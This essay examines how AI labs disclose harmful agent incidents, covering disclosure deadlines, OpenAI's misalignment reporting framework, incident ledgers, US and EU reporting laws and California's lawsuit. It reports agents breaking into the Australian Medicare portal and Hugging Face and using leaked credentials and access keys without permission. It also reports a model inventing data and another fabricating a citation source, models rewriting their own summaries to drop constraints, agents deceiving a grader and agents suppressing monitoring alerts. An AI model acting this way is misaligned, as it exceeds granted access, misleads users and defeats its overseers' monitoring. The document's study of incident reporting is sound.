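Coordinated disclosure limits the delay before publication. The finder privately sends the maker a report, which should contain enough evidence to reproduce the problem, and the two then agree on a publication date. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days, plus another 30 for users to install the fix if the maker releases it within the 90. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally allows 45 days. The deadline puts pressure on the maker because the finder can publish when it expires, even if the maker disagrees.

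If the maker doesn't answer, the finder should try another channel and then ask a coordinator such as CERT/CC to find somebody responsible. After that, publication may be the only way to get a response. Adnan Khan published after Cline had not answered his reports for 39 days. Under a 90-day deadline he would have waited until 1 April, but the theft had probably happened by early February. When a maker is silent, a long deadline protects nobody because no one is using the time to write a fix. The finder can also publish a short warning first, telling users which function to disable, and publish the method later.

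OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws the company finds in other makers' software, including those its agents find. The August 2025 version doesn't commit OpenAI to strict timelines. OpenAI publishes if the maker gives permission, if there is credible evidence of attacks, or if publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public. It may also publish if the maker doesn't reply. This lets OpenAI act quickly in an emergency, but a maker can't tell how long it has before OpenAI publishes.

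These procedures suit faults in software better than faults in a model's behaviour. OpenAI's policy is not to assign CVE entries to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its rules) or other unsafe model behaviour, and it asks people to report these through separate channels. Nelson considers CVE entries a decent guide to what agent disclosures should achieve, but an entry typically lists the affected versions of a product. An agent's failure may depend on the model, harness, tools and task together, so a useful entry would have to describe all four.

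### When an operator's agents harm somebody else

The usual procedure also assumes that the finder did not cause the harm, but OpenAI has had to notify organisations that its own agents had interfered with. In his AI newsletter, thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the criteria OpenAI announced in September 2026. OpenAI would start with cases in which its models may have bypassed an organisation's security controls or made an online service less available, and cases in which misaligned behaviour had harmed a website or service. By the time of the announcement, it had notified dozens of organisations. It published anonymised summaries and let each organisation decide whether and when to make its incident public.

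Mackenzie Arnold objects, in remarks that Mowshowitz reports, that other reporting systems allow delays of at most 90 days and almost never defer to the target, partly because the party at fault could bribe or threaten the target into silence. There is no sign that OpenAI did either. A victim may have a good reason to stay anonymous while its systems are still open to attack. But other organizations may have the same weakness, and the victim isn't responsible for warning them.

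OpenAI could satisfy both concerns by withholding a victim's name but publishing the method and dates after a fixed period. Its anonymised summaries do part of this, but they sort the activity into types, such as using exposed credentials or getting past access controls, that are too general for most operators to act on.

Secrecy can also fail. The New York Times, relying partly on outside researchers, reported that OpenAI's agents had meddled with websites of the US Education and Commerce departments and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI then confirmed the Commerce and SEC incidents. The Commerce incident was more serious because the agents used credentials they had found online to take data from the Census Bureau's site. In the SEC case, they only shared public data on a forum.

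### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the Medicare portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers the country's public health insurance. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian government in September. In TechRadar, the co-founder of Mitiga counts 84 days between the breach and the notice. He classes the breach as an incident from training or evaluation, so it is not evidence about OpenAI's commercial agents.

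For those 84 days, the agency may have had no reason to look for the access, find out which data the agents had reached or close the route they used. It might also have lost the evidence. By day 84, an organisation that deletes its access logs after 60 days has lost the relevant entries, and one that keeps them for 90 days has six days left to check them.

A faster decision to notify would have saved only part of this time. OpenAI did not discover the access until August, and only better monitoring or an earlier search could have shortened the month or more that passed before then. The delay between discovery and notice is harder to justify, because OpenAI could have sent a first notice with the address, the time and the words "we are still investigating" before it understood what the agents had done.

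Other laboratories have been slow too. According to the same article, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials had known and chosen not to disclose it. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, OpenAI replied that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI promised criteria for such cases and published them on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*.

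The framework covers misalignment, which OpenAI defines broadly as behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a case. The safety and alignment teams then establish what happened, whether it affected anybody outside the company and whether to publish. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

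| Track | Cases | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Need little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Need more technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, possibly involving third parties | None |

A published report should describe what happened, any harm, how OpenAI found the behaviour and what it will do next. OpenAI can publish before it has solved the problem. It used to wait until it had several cases to combine, or include them in the documents released with a new model. OpenAI admits that its disclosures were "ad hoc", according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

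The first six reports came out the same day. In one, an unreleased model in training rewrote the summaries it used to continue its work, adding instructions to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 cases of this kind of editing. In another, a model looking for earnings figures used exposed access keys without permission, still failed to find the figures, and invented them. A third model worked out the answer to a question about lake sizes, then uploaded its own file to the internet to cite as a source.

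These cases are useful to anyone who runs similar agents. An operator could check, for example, whether its monitor compares each summary with the full session. The cases can't be used to estimate how often such behaviour occurs, and OpenAI warns against doing so. It also says the six cases do not represent the full range or severity of those it knows about.

The framework's main weakness is that it sets no deadline for the most serious cases. The break-in at Hugging Face would have gone on the large-investigation track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). OpenAI announced that break-in a day after confirming it, but the framework would not require it to be as quick again. A better rule would set a deadline for a short first notice but not for the full report.

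The two existing deadlines cover only part of the delay. One of the six cases dated from October 2025 and became public 11 months later. If the count starts when staff assign a case to a track, even a case that old can meet a six-day target.

Gulf News points out that the framework is voluntary and that OpenAI runs it, so outsiders see only what the company decides to release. CNA reports that OpenAI acknowledged some earlier incidents, including an intrusion into the software registry RubyGems, only after outsiders made them public. The company seems to accept part of this criticism. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

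### Manifold's ledger of 59 incidents

Disclosure was slow in most publicly known cases. Manifold Security's ledger covers 59 incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which an agent did something harmful that its operator had not intended. The median time from the agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, IT Brew reports. Operators revealed the exact model and version in only 12% of cases and the full root cause in 24%. Ninety-two percent of the details about how agents were set up, such as their standing instructions and reasoning settings, were missing or incomplete.

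Manifold sells AI security, so it benefits if disclosure looks inadequate, but how it chose its cases probably matters more. The ledger contains only publicly reported incidents, so it leaves out failures that operators have kept quiet and recent ones that will become public later. An incident from September 2026 could be in the October ledger only if somebody had disclosed it within about two months. Both gaps make disclosure look faster than it is.

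However, the 70 days include more than hesitation, because the count starts when the agent acts, which may be long before the operator notices. Anthropic took seven months to notice its January incident, and no disclosure policy could have shortened that delay.

Companies can let others learn from an incident without publishing it themselves or being named. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes two cases that companies shared anonymously during an assessment in early 2026. METR grades each incident by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop it. However, METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies did not report or did not notice.

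### What the law requires

The EU, California and New York have laws on reporting serious AI incidents. All three are aimed at the developers of the most powerful models, and none covers every unauthorised act by an agent.

| Law | Who reports | Events covered | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
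| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Critical safety incidents, defined below | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of similarly large models | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

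The EU's code of practice for these models, which OpenAI has signed, sets specific deadlines for what counts as "undue delay". Developers who follow it send a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither of the code's main categories, security breaches and serious harm. The AI Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, but it will have little effect until the postponed high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest.

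California's definition is narrow. It covers loss of control of a model, or theft of its weights (the numbers that make it work), only if this causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

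The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so California would probably require a report only if the incident fell into that last category. Some of the agents tried to deceive a grader, but lawyers could dispute whether this subverted OpenAI's controls and whether it made a catastrophe more likely. The Medicare case would be even harder to fit into that category, although it mattered a great deal to the agency involved.

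The invoice company falls outside all three laws because it only uses a model. It may still have duties under data-protection law. If the leaked file contained Europeans' personal data, the company would normally have 72 hours to tell the data-protection authority. California and New York generally require companies to notify residents within 30 days if certain kinds of personal information leak. A stolen repository token alone would not normally trigger these duties.

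Reporting to a regulator doesn't warn other operators. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, which may make developers more candid but keeps the details from companies with the same weakness. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, makes shared reporting of serious AI-enabled cyber incidents a priority.

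### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting its agents enter other organisations' systems. The state also claims that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing are a public nuisance, meaning a harm that affects a community or a large number of people.

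OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into Hugging Face. The state has yet to prove its wider allegations that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, deceived the public, and broke the law in doing so. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, California Attorney General Bonta also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. No court had ruled on any of these allegations in the week of the filing.

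Bonta called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents". That number comes from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It does not refer to 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants a court order requiring OpenAI to monitor its agents and secure its testing environments. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be at most $200,000 per defendant, though the state could count violations in other ways. The court order would probably matter more to the company.

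OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit singles out one company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July. But Bonta uses some of the company's disclosures against it, including its October report that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

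Other companies may conclude that publishing less is safer. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding the extent of the problem, so silence carries a legal risk too. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to stay silent by penalising companies that conceal incidents and giving some protection to those that report promptly, without excusing the harm.

### What outside evaluators may check

In the week of the suit, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the task, the evaluators can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models, and can speak to the staff responsible.

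- Apollo Research will examine whether selected models, including unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. It will see behaviour that OpenAI has flagged and records of when staff intervened.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs in the later stages of training.
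- Goodfire will analyse models while they are training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings.

This is much better access than outsiders usually have, and it could reveal failures that OpenAI hasn't noticed. Apollo can see flagged behaviour and interventions, which could also reveal unpublished incidents. But none of the four has the announced task of checking whether OpenAI has notified every affected organisation or published every serious case. An evaluator could do this by comparing the internal records for a random sample of flagged cases with what OpenAI told the victims and the public.
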